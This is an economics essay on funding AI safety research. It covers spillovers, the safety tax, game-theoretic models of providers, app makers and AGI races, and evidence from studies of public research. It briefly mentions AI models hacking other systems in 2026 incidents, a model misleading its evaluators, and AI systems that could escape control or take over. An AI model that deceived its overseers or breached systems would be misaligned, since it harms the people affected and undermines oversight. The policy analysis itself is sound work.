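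In the spillover case, each unit of computing spent on safety research advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research. This extra progress brings better models to customers sooner, so a given amount of safety research delays them less and customers lose less. A regulator that knew this could get more safety research within the same limits.

If the regulator must set the company's shares before learning whether there is a spillover, the best fixed rule puts 14.5% into safety. This assumes Gan's baseline limit on lost services and that customers can use all the computing that becomes free after the takeoff. Under that rule, the chance of catastrophe is about 58% without a spillover and 59% with one. A regulator that knew about the spillover in advance could reduce the chance to about 53%, so most of the harm from the spillover in this scenario comes from the regulator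 not knowing about it.

This result depends on a regulator that can turn the extra speed into extra safety. Companies in a race might keep the speed instead. The regulator would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult even for the companies. Gan notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for a single week when it estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety.

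### When cheaper computing raises or lowers safety

A capability spillover can act like a fall in the price of computing. If safety researchers discover a trick that halves the cost of training and running models, companies can afford more performance and more safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, work out when this makes a disaster more likely. In their model, competing companies buy computing power and divide it between the two:

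performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a company does not cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 90% chance of no disaster. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing, and A and B are constants. The parameter θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a high safety tax.

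If the companies are identical, cheaper computing makes them less safe when θ is greater than α/β and safer when θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a company that is 90% safe doubles its computing for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, its odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 16% and it becomes 88% safe. If θ is 0.5, its odds rise by 19% and it becomes more than 91% safe.

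Jensen and colleagues vary θ instead of estimating it for real AI systems, so their model doesn't show whether cheaper computing is currently good or bad. It does suggest a reason to fund research that reduces the safety tax. Such research could push θ below the threshold, and cheaper computing would then make AI safer.

In the model, funders who subsidise the most careful company usually reduce the risk if it takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often increase the risk if it is only somewhat more careful. A modest subsidy can intensify the race, while a very large one puts the company so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Funding published research avoids some of this problem because it doesn't favour one competitor.

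### Whether accidents are useful warnings

The remaining claim is that safety research can weaken the demand for regulation. This is the second part of the September 2026 forum argument about outside money replacing company money. Visible failures alarm companies, governments and voters, who then demand more safety. If charities pay for work that prevents those failures, the alarm and the pressure fade, and the world may end up no safer in the long run.

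The argument applies only while AI systems are too weak to take over, when people can survive a failure and learn from the warning. Once systems are capable of taking over, inadequate safety could lead directly to catastrophe, so strong protections become essential. The argument holds that if those protections are likely to be inadequate, a serious but contained accident beforehand might help by prompting governments to agree on a treaty.

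The events of 2026 offer some support. OpenAI increased its safety efforts after the Hugging Face breach. The White House accord calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack other systems, and Infosecurity Magazine connects that wording to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The warnings quickly got the attention of the president and the industry's leaders, but by the end of September they had led only to a voluntary agreement.

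The obvious objection is that this argument counts preventable harm as useful. Suppose a safety method would prevent ten accidents that each do $100 million of damage, but letting them happen would make a law to prevent a $500 billion catastrophe more likely. The expected saving would equal the $1 billion in damage if the accidents reduced the chance of the catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but nobody knows how to estimate the actual effect, and the victims of the accidents would never have agreed to the trade. Many people would consider it wrong to withhold the method from them even if the expected saving were greater than the damage.

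Researchers can also produce warnings with less harm by provoking failures in controlled tests and publishing the results. In his defence of human feedback, Christiano argued that the method makes it easier to create realistic examples of dangerous behaviour, such as a model that misleads its evaluators. He also doubted that leaving superficial problems unfixed would force companies to look for deeper solutions, since they would probably find another quick fix. Laboratory demonstrations don't require anyone to get hurt, though they may alarm people less than real accidents do.

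Even if the argument is right, it does not count against all safety research. It does not apply to ambitious alignment projects or work on verifying treaties, because these prevent few accidents in the near term. It applies more strongly to a design like CaMeL, which could prevent many visible failures at once if it were widely adopted. But safer designs take years to develop and adopt, and nobody knows how soon AI systems will become capable of taking over. A funder who held back such a design to preserve the warnings those failures provide could easily release it too late.

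## What economic models say about whether companies invest too little

Whether companies invest too little in safety depends partly on how they respond to one another. A model provider may spend less if it expects its customers to fix problems themselves, and the customers may spend less if the provider has already fixed them. Economists study such responses with game theory, working out what each player would do if it correctly anticipated the others, given the order in which they move and what each stands to gain. Three recent models of AI companies reach different conclusions, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions about costs and timing.

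### One provider and ten customers

In Tsoy's model, a single provider sells access to a language model to m competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use it to run a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot saves money but sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which costs the agency fines or reputation. The players move in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, n.
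2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety training to do for its own use, k.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

A firm's cost of producing one unit is:

cost = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the rest is the cost of accidents. The constant b determines how expensive accidents are, and β determines how quickly they become rarer with more training. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general training transfers to a firm's own task. If ρ is 0.5, 25 units of the provider's training do as much for a firm as 5 units of its own. But unlike a firm's own training, which helps only that firm, the provider's training helps every firm at once.

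The sum k + n^ρ is a firm's effective safety. A firm keeps adding to it until the next unit would cost more than the accidents it prevents. If k_m is the level at which this happens, the firm's best response to the provider is:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Each firm has a target amount of training and buys whatever part of it the provider has not supplied. Suppose the target is 8 units, each unit costs 1, and β is 1. Going from 7 to 8 units saves a firm about 1.14 in accident costs, but going from 8 to 9 would save only 0.89, less than the unit costs, so the firm stops at 8.

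In the basic model, the provider bears no accident costs. It does safety training because its customer firms will pay more for a safer AI system. The provider bargains with each firm over the price, and with a flat subscription fee it collects a share φ of what its training saves the firm, where φ is its bargaining power.

Suppose there are ten firms, ρ and φ are both 0.5, and training costs the provider 1 per unit too. As long as the firms are still buying some safety training, the two key amounts are:

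provider's choice = (m × φ × ρ)^(1/(1−ρ)) = (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 6.25

cheapest for the industry = (m × ρ)^(1/(1−ρ)) = (10 × 0.5)² = 25

The provider stops at 6.25 because one more unit would save the ten firms about 1.93 in total, but the provider would collect only half of that, which is less than the unit costs. The benefit to the industry as a whole would be the full 1.93.

The table shows the results for different levels of upstream training. The first unit of n is free because it stands for the safety the AI model has before any extra training.

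| Upstream training (n) | Each firm adds | Provider's cost | Firms' total cost | Combined cost | Effective safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra training) | 7 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 8 |
| 6.25 (provider's choice) | 5.5 | 5.25 | 55 | 60.25 | 8 |
| 25 (cheapest) | 3 | 24 | 30 | 54 | 8 |
| 64 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 63 | 8 |
| 100 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 99 | 10 |

Moving from 6.25 to 25 units of extra training would save the industry 6.25 but leave the provider worse off. Compared with no extra training, 25 units would save the firms 40. The provider would collect 20 of that and spend 24. The firms could easily cover the provider's loss, but they bargain after it has spent the money, when they no longer have a reason to reimburse it. The provider resembles Arrow's inventor, who cannot collect the full value of an invention, except that here the uncollected value stays with paying customers rather than going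 to rivals.

The form of the fee also matters. If firms pay per token (a small piece of text) instead of a flat subscription, each sale costs them more and they lose business to competitors. A payment then hurts a firm more than it helps the provider, so the two agree on a smaller one. With ten firms selling moderately similar products, the provider would choose about 4.1 units instead of 6.25.

### When upstream spending adds no safety

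Effective safety is 8 in the first four rows of the table. Until the provider supplies the whole target by itself, extra upstream training only lets the firms buy less safety themselves. This can save a lot of money, but it doesn't prevent any more accidents.

In this model, outside funding can completely crowd out the industry's own safety work. Suppose a charity starts paying for safety training of the provider's model, and its training is exactly as useful as the provider's. The first 5.25 units replace the provider's own work, and the next 57.75 replace the firms' work. The charity has then spent 63 units and the industry has saved 60.25, but the products are exactly as safe as before, and only spending beyond those 63 units makes them safer.

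Three features of the example make crowding out look more complete than it probably would be in practice. The first is that all ten firms have the same target. Suppose five of them cared less about accidents and had a target of 2. With 6.25 units of upstream training, they would already have 2.5 and would buy nothing themselves. Increasing upstream training to 25 would leave the five careful firms at 8 and raise the careless ones from 2.5 to 5. Advocates of upstream work have such firms in mind when they talk about downstream developers who do no safety research.

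The example also has only ten firms, and the provider's incentive to supply safety grows with its number of customers because each pays for the same training. If the target stayed at 8, a provider with more than 32 customers would supply all the safety itself. A charity's money would then displace the provider's spending instead of the customers'.

Most importantly for foundational research, n is the amount of safety training one model receives, so a discovery about how to train models would be better represented as a fall in the price of safety. Suppose researchers found a method that halved the cost of safety training for every firm. With β at 1, each firm's target would rise from 8 to 11.3, because units that used to cost more than they saved would now be worth buying. The industry's combined spending would fall from 60.25 to about 47, so products would become both safer and cheaper. In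 this economic model, a funder who wants to prevent accidents should pay for better methods before paying to apply existing methods to one company's AI model.

### Why competing firms may buy more safety than their industry wants

In Tsoy's model, competition raises firms' safety spending because a travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. With ten firms and moderately similar products, a firm gains four times as much as the industry does from a given fall in that firm's costs.

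The figure of 25 in the table therefore reflects the cheapest way to meet a safety target that the firms chose while competing. If the provider and all ten firms made every decision together to maximise their total profit, they would choose much less safety. With β at 1, the provider would do about 18.6 units of training, the firms would do none, and effective safety would fall from 8 to 4.3. Joint ventures and mergers intended to remedy underinvestment could therefore backfire, since an industry that coordinates its safety spending could also agree to reduce it.

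Total profit is a poor standard for judging safety. Tsoy also calculates a broader measure that includes what customers gain from cheaper products. By that measure, the ideal target in the example is about 7.7, close to what competition delivers. This still leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. When Tsoy adds this harm in an extension, the ideal amount of safety does not always rise. Safer models are cheaper to use, so firms use them more, and if training cannot remove most of the harm, the added harm from extra use can outweigh the benefit of safer models.

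The model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers frequent, fairly small errors that cost the firm money and become steadily rarer with more training data. A one-in-a-million failure that mostly hurts outsiders would hardly affect a firm's target. The finding that competing firms invest plenty in safety is therefore plausible for errors such as bad advice about cancelled holidays, but it hardly applies to AI systems that escape human control.

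### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses an economic model to compare safety rules for the company that trains an AI model, the company that adapts it, or both. It shows that a rule for only the adapting company can make products less safe than no rule at all.

The players are a model developer and an app maker. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both. The two companies then agree on how to split their revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the product, and the app maker either makes it safer or leaves the market, in which case neither company earns anything. In the simplest version, customers pay for safety, so revenue equals the finished product's safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

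Suppose the two companies split revenue equally. Without any rule, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches a level of 0.5. A level of 1 would maximise their combined profit. Each company pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both invest too little.

If the regulator requires the app maker to reach at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds, the finished product becomes slightly less safe. The developer can stop all its safety work, because the app maker will have to bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. The app maker does so and just about breaks even, while the developer saves its entire safety budget.

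| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Finished product's safety | Developer's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the app maker | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the app maker | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum for the app maker between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Safety falls most, by a quarter, when the minimum is just above 0.375. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one moderately above 0.5 improves the product. A "weak" rule in this model is therefore one the companies would have met anyway.

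In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. A supplier has less reason to check its food if it knows that every restaurant will.

Rules that bind both companies avoid the problem. In the last row of the table, the product is twice as safe as it would be without rules, and both companies earn more. They could not have reached this outcome by agreement alone, because the app maker moves last and would earn more by adding only 0.25. The developer knows this, so neither would keep to the agreement. Under the law, each company can invest knowing that the other must invest too, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

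The result does not depend on these particular numbers. In the simple version, some weak rule backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both companies get part of the revenue. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) extends the proof to companies that invest in performance as well as safety. The extended proof covers every case with quadratic costs in which the companies would invest in both without regulation.

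The proof shows only that backfiring is possible. In almost 50,000 simulated games, Laufer and his co-authors let the companies renegotiate their revenue split after hearing about the rule. Weak rules still backfired, but only within a narrow range and with modest effects, and rules that helped both companies were more common. The researchers present these findings as possibilities, not as measurements of any actual law. They also suggest that competition between model developers could weaken the effect, because app makers could choose a supplier that had already done its share.

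### Why Tsoy does not find this effect

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for downstream firms never lowers safety. In the worked example, any standard up to 8 changes nothing. A standard of 9 would make each firm buy one more unit, and the provider would still choose 6.25.

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems to matter most. In Laufer's game, the companies fix their revenue shares before the developer does any work. If the developer leaves all the safety work to the app maker, it still collects half the revenue and pays none of the extra cost. Tsoy's provider bargains after choosing how to train its model, when every firm can see how much work remains. If it leaves more to the firms, they gain less from the model and will pay less for it, so the provider bears part of the cost of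 the work it leaves. A tougher standard for the firms raises that cost.

The two models also differ in what they assume a downstream company does without a rule. In Laufer's model, the app maker adds 0.25 whatever it receives, so if the developer does less, the finished product is less safe. A weak rule forces the app maker to make up the difference, as the developer would like. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms always make up the difference to reach their target, so the provider can already leave work to them. A standard below that target therefore doesn't give the provider a new way to shift work downstream.

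Tsoy's timing probably better describes a provider that can change its prices whenever it releases a model, while Laufer's fits a long contract that sets each side's share of revenue in advance. A regulator could reasonably worry more about backfiring in industries where such contracts are common.

The models also differ on how much it matters who carries the legal burden. In an extension of Tsoy's model, shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider changes neither safety spending nor anyone's profit, because the provider charges more. This result holds only if the companies can write contracts that cover safety spending as well as fees. In Laufer's model, the companies cannot make binding promises about safety, so it matters a great deal which of them the law targets.

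### What happens when more companies race

Neither of these models includes a race to build the most advanced AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm's only decision is how to divide its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI.

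The model's main result is that dividing the same total resources among more firms moves money from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. This result depends on the assumptions that the prize for being first is very large and that money spent on speed is not available for safety.

A firm can expect to benefit from somebody building AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Once there are more firms than that, each expects to end up worse off, yet they all keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

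A race much simpler than the researchers' model shows how such a number can arise. Suppose several firms with equal budgets compete for a prize worth 100. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the firms' total spending on speed. The winner's chance of causing a disaster equals the fraction of its budget that it spent on speed. A disaster destroys the prize and costs every firm 20.

| Number of firms | Share of budgets spent on speed | Expected gain per firm |
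|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 29.4 |
| 3 | 36% | 14.3 |
| 7 | 42% | 0 |
| 10 | 43% | −2.9 |

The critical number in this toy race is seven. With ten firms, each expects to lose 2.9, and all would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out would expect to lose 8.5, because the other nine would carry on and it would have given up its chance at the prize. If each firm stood to lose 100 in a disaster instead of 20, the critical number would be three. The threshold therefore depends on the size of that loss, and an industry could cross it without any new competitors if its firms came to expect larger losses from a disaster.

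In the researchers' full model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms put enough of the extra resources into safety, but more likely when the number is above it. Restricting access to computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a race among many companies and increase it in a race between two or three. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both speed and safety.

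The researchers also think a firm could help by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, because its rivals would then slow down too. A government project that credibly committed to putting safety first could have a similar effect on private companies.

The comparison between few firms and many holds the industry's total resources constant, so it does not show what happens when a new company arrives with its own money. But the general direction does not depend on this one model, since adding companies also raises the total risk in the cases Gan calculates with a race model.

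### Where the models disagree

All three models give some reason to expect companies to invest too little, but the causes differ. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests too little because its customers keep part of the value. In Laufer's model, both companies invest too little because each pays for its own work but shares the revenue. In the model of a race to AGI, firms neglect safety because a rival might win while they are being careful, and because they ignore the losses a catastrophe would cause other people and companies.

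The models reach different conclusions about competition because they describe different kinds of it. In Tsoy's model, having more customers gives the provider a stronger reason to invest, and rivalry between those customers can push their own spending above what the industry would choose. In the race to AGI, having more rivals makes each developer less careful. Travel agencies compete by lowering their costs, and safety helps them do so by preventing expensive accidents. Safety slows a company down, which is a disadvantage in a race where being first is worth more than anything else. Encouraging competition could therefore improve safety among app makers but reduce it among frontier developers.

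The models disagree most about outside money. In Tsoy's example, a charity has to spend 63 before products become any safer. In Laufer's simple game, the same kind of gift has its full effect without a minimum spend. If a charity raised the base model's safety by 0.1, and the developer's costs depended only on what it added itself, the developer and the app maker would each still add 0.25, and the finished product would reach 0.6 instead of 0.5. In the AGI race model, giving every firm more resources could reduce or increase the risk, depending on the number of firms.

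The difference between no effect and full effect comes entirely from what each model assumes about the value of extra safety. In Tsoy's model, firms stop valuing extra safety once accidents are rare enough, while in Laufer's, customers pay the same amount for every improvement. Tsoy's assumption seems more realistic for ordinary errors, where most businesses aim for an acceptable failure rate and then stop. If so, funders should expect substantial crowding out when they pay for work that companies already buy.

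None of the three models includes the knowledge spillovers that worried Nelson and Arrow. In Tsoy's model, the provider shares its safety work only with its own customers. In Laufer's, the developer passes its safety work to one app maker. In the model of the race to AGI, a catastrophe would harm all the firms, but they don't share their safety research with each other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI when safety knowledge is fully shared. Each firm chooses how fast to develop AI and can change its speed at any time in response to the other. A common safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

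Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot show whether companies underinvest, because the threshold rises by itself and neither firm pays for it. But it shows how they might respond if public research moved faster. When the danger of getting ahead of the threshold is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for it to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist. Faster safety progress makes waiting easier to sustain because the wait is shorter, but firms may still race when the threshold rises almost as fast as they can develop AI. In Gan's model, by contrast, more productive safety research usually led companies to speed up.

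Shared lessons can also make companies too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. A firm that wants the advantage of being first may release too early. But it may also wait to learn from a rival's release instead of taking the risk itself, and if enough firms do this, too few enter the market. A company that discovers a safety problem by releasing a product gives others the same kind of free information as one that publishes a paper, but bears much more of the cost.

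## Measured spillovers from basic research and what carries them

No one seems to have directly measured how far AI safety research spreads between organisations. But economists have measured spillovers from other research, including medical science, the work of corporate laboratories and research funded by the US government. Their results give a rough idea of how much of an advance reaches people who did not fund it, and how.

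### How economists look for spillovers

No one pays for a spillover, so economists have to infer it from other records. One method is to compare what a single technology cost to develop with what it was worth to everyone who used it. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, point out that economists rarely write case studies of failures, so this method tends to exaggerate the typical return.

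Another way to measure spillovers is to check whether companies do better when other companies do more research. But both may have a common cause. If batteries suddenly look promising, every battery company will spend more on research and also earn more, as if they were learning from one another. Careful researchers therefore look for changes in research spending that had nothing to do with how promising the research was, such as those caused by a new tax credit. Even these studies mostly miss benefits that arrive in a distant industry or decades later.

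Patent citations are more direct evidence of spillovers. When a company's patent cites a scientific paper, the inventors may have used the paper's findings, or they may have cited it for show. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) therefore compared patents with a 1994 survey of corporate laboratory managers. Companies whose patents often cited other companies' papers also tended to report that other companies' findings had helped them, so citations are an imperfect but reasonable sign of use.

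### Learning from competitors and losing sales to them

When a company does research, other companies may learn from it, but they may also lose customers to whatever it invents. If the lost sales outweighed the learning, companies might be doing too much research, as in an arms race. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how close companies are in technology and, separately, in the products they sell.

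Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, explain the calculation. For each company, they work out what share of its patents falls into each of 426 classes of technology. The closeness of companies A and B is then:

closeness = Σ(A's share × B's share) ÷ √(Σ(A's share)² × Σ(B's share)²)

Suppose company A has half its patents in speech recognition and half in cameras, while all of B's are in speech recognition. Their closeness is 0.5 ÷ √0.5, or about 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1. If B has built up $100 million of research, it adds $71 million to the pool of research A can learn from. The same formula, applied to sales in each industry, measures how directly they compete. If A sells only cameras and B sells only phone systems, A can learn from B without losing customers to it.

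Bloom and colleagues used changes in tax credits to isolate the effect of companies' research spending. They found that other companies gain more by learning from the research than they lose in sales to the company that did it, and that society gains at least twice as much from the research as that company does. Lucking and colleagues repeated the work with data up to 2015 and nearly three times as many companies. They estimated that extra research returns 14% to the company and 58% to society. Spillovers rose during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004, then returned to roughly their 1980s level.

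By these figures, a company captures about a quarter of the value of its research, far more than Nordhaus's 2.2%. The estimates probably differ because Nordhaus counted what consumers gain, while these figures are based on the value and productivity of companies. The safety method in the worked example costs $10 million and creates $80 million of value. An inventor who captured 2.2% of that value would receive about $1.8 million and wouldn't pay for the method, but one who captured a quarter would receive $20 million and would. Even the second inventor wouldn't fund the method if it cost $30 million.

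Frontier AI companies would be hard to study this way. The method relies on companies that share either a technology or customers, but not both, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share both.

Bloom and colleagues also found that research by smaller companies benefits society less, because these companies tend to work in technological niches where few others can use what they learn. Something similar may apply to safety research. A method that only works for an unusual design such as Scientist AI has very few potential users until other developers adopt that design, compared with the many who could use a method for standard language models today.

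### Medical grants and company patents

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the largest single funder of medical research. Committees of scientists score grant applications, and each institute, which covers a group of diseases, then funds its applications in order of rank until the money runs out. An application just above the cutoff is probably about as good as one just below it, so funding near the cutoff is close to random.

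Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the cutoffs for public research grants to measure how public funding affects company research. They divided medical research into areas that each combined a disease with a scientific approach, such as cancer and cell signalling. In some years, an area happened to have more applications just above the cutoff than just below it, and so received extra funding. They counted the patents that drug and biotechnology companies later obtained in each area.

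An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more company patents, or one for every two to three grants. The count includes patents on related work that cited no NIH-funded research. This total would not have risen if public money had simply replaced company research, so public research seems to add to private research, at least in medicine.

About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, which fits Nelson's account of basic research. A funder who counted only the intended benefits would have missed these patents.

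The benefits came slowly. Of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985, only 20% had contributed to a patent within ten years, though later grants were on course to do better. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

### Returns for a whole economy

Jones and Summers avoid the problem of tracing individual spillovers by comparing everything a country spends on research with everything it gains in productivity. Suppose the United States stopped all research for a year and then carried on exactly as before. It would save a year's research spending, but its income would be a year behind where it would have been, for good. The benefit of each dollar of research is therefore:

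benefit per dollar = (g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person, about 1.8% in the United States, and x ÷ y is the share of national income that goes to research, about 2.7%. The discount rate r is how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed. At a rate of 5%, a dollar of research brings benefits worth about $13.

This total includes the cost of failed and duplicated projects, which case studies usually omit. But it attributes all economic growth to research and assumes that the benefits arrive immediately. If they took ten years and research caused only half of growth, the figure would fall to about $4. *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the American think tank ITIF, cites an estimate of $5 from an earlier version of the paper. Other corrections raise the figure, because national income barely reflects some of the most valuable results of research, such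 as longer lives.

The calculation gives an average, but a funder needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. It also combines government and company research. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* describes how economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied government research separately. They found 218 large changes in the research budgets of five American agencies between 1947 and 2019, and read documents from the time to learn why each happened. They excluded changes that responded to the state of the economy and kept those with other causes, such as the space race.

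When the US government's accumulated stock of research grew by 1%, the country's productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) tended to be 0.2% higher eight to 15 years later. Civilian research had a larger effect than military research but took longer. The number of PhDs, researchers and books on technology also rose after research budgets increased.

Seventy years of one country's history is a small sample, and politicians may spend more on research when they expect it to succeed. Clancy compares the result with a 2024 study by Dyèvre, who matched companies with the government research most relevant to them. A 1% increase in government research raised these companies' productivity by about 0.024% after five years, which equals about five days of normal American growth.

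*The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) projects that productivity would rise by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more if Congress funded all the extra research it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act.

### Benefits that go abroad

American research also benefits people who pay no American taxes. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, applied the same method to 69 other economies from 1980 to 2019. When the US government increased its research funding by an amount equal to 1% of its research stock, foreign productivity gradually rose by about 1%, with a peak after some 12 years. (The earlier work on American productivity scaled its results differently, so the 1% and the 0.2% are not comparable.)

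From these results, De Souza and colleagues estimate that the United States captures at most about half of the productivity gains from its civilian research. A government that considers only its own citizens will therefore turn down some projects that are worthwhile for the world. For example, it would refuse to spend $60 million on research worth $100 million, because only $50 million of the benefit would stay at home. For the same reason, Blomquist and colleagues worry that each country will leave AI safety research to others.

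But in other advanced economies with suitable data, research by companies and universities rose slightly, rather than falling, when American public funding increased. Data on research spending were too poor to check whether the same was true in the developing countries that gained the most productivity.

The estimates are less certain than a sample of 69 countries might suggest. Every country experienced the same change in the American budget in the same year, so the evidence effectively comes from about 40 years of budgets. De Souza and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error do not account for events that affect many countries at once. Their finding that benefits cross borders is more credible than their estimate of the exact share.

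### Why companies publish less when rivals use their work

Companies know that others read their research, and this seems to affect how much research they do. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), the published version of their 2020 paper, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer examined 800,000 papers published by scientists at American companies between 1980 and 2015. They counted how often a company's own patents cited its papers and how often its rivals' patents did, giving more weight to closer rivals.

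Companies published more when their own inventors used the research and less when rivals used it. Investors also placed a lower value on research that rivals used, even though rivals presumably cite good papers more than bad ones, which should make the research they cite look more valuable. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect, but a plausible explanation is that leaks to rivals hurt the companies that did the research.

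Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto was one of the most inventive corporate laboratories of the 1970s, but many of its ideas ended up making money for Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. Xerox still recovered its investment for a time, because the centre also produced the laser printer, which was close to Xerox's main business.

Rivals have come to use companies' research more, relative to the companies' own use of it. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a company's own patents were about as likely to cite its research as rivals' patents were in 1990. By 2015, rivals' patents were twice as likely to cite it. Research made up only a fifth of the $337 billion that American businesses spent on research and development in 2018.

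Many of the companies that benefit are not rivals. Companies with at least one cited paper received an average of about 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents. After weighting for how directly the companies competed, the average was 3.1. A company loses little when a business in another market uses its findings, though it also earns nothing.

Basic research probably reaches the widest range of users. Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde used confidential data on French companies to separate basic from applied research and, in Arora and colleagues' summary, argued that basic research has broader spillovers. Arora and colleagues themselves found spillovers from companies' papers but not from their patents, which is consistent with this.

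This suggests that AI companies will publish less as competition increases. Strauss and colleagues suspect this has happened at Google DeepMind. Safety research may be a partial exception, since companies have some reason to help their rivals avoid accidents. This exception is least likely to hold for safety work that also improves products. A company that discovered an equivalent of training on human feedback today would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret.

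### Papers, patents and people

Universities produce papers, inventions and trained people, and companies may respond differently to each. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, measured all three for publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2015. They estimated how relevant each university's output was to each company, for example by comparing the text of PhD dissertations with the company's patents. To isolate causal effects, they used changes in federal research budgets that depended on the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees in charge.

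The table shows what happened when the supply of each increased by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something typically varies.

| What increased | Company patents | Company papers | Leading scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant scientific papers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Relevant PhD dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Relevant university patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |

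Papers alone had almost no effect on company research, while trained people increased both research and profits. University inventions reduced both, perhaps because start-ups used the inventions to compete with established companies. The researchers conclude that the public science that matters to these companies is "both excludable and rivalrous", the opposite of a public good. For example, a scientist who takes a job at one company is not available to another.

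This seems to conflict with Azoulay and colleagues' study of NIH grants, where public research led to more company patents. Part of the explanation is that medicine is unusual, since Arora and colleagues also found that papers somewhat encouraged company research in the life sciences. Grants also pay for people as well as papers, and Azoulay and colleagues counted patents by small companies as well as large ones. Outside medicine, a 2022 study by Myers and Lanahan found that for every patent by a company with a US Department of Energy grant, other inventors produced three more. Public research may therefore help new companies more than it helps the established ones in the table.

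The 2023 results also measure how much research companies do, not how much they benefit. A company might read a paper describing a better way to train its models, adopt the method and cancel a research project it no longer needs. Its research would fall even though the paper had helped it. A funder of AI safety would welcome that outcome, provided the models became safer.

The results suggest that whether funding crowds out companies' own work depends on what the funder pays for. Training researchers seems to increase that work. Backing a start-up that sells safety tools is more likely to replace some of it, which is a loss only if the tools are worse than what the companies would have built.

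### Who can use a published finding

Around 1990, the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that companies need absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise a valuable idea and apply it, to use outside knowledge, and that they develop this ability partly by doing their own research. A company that has closed its laboratory may have nobody left who would notice a paper that solves its problem. Many large American companies have withdrawn from basic research since the 1980s, which could help explain why papers had so little effect on them.

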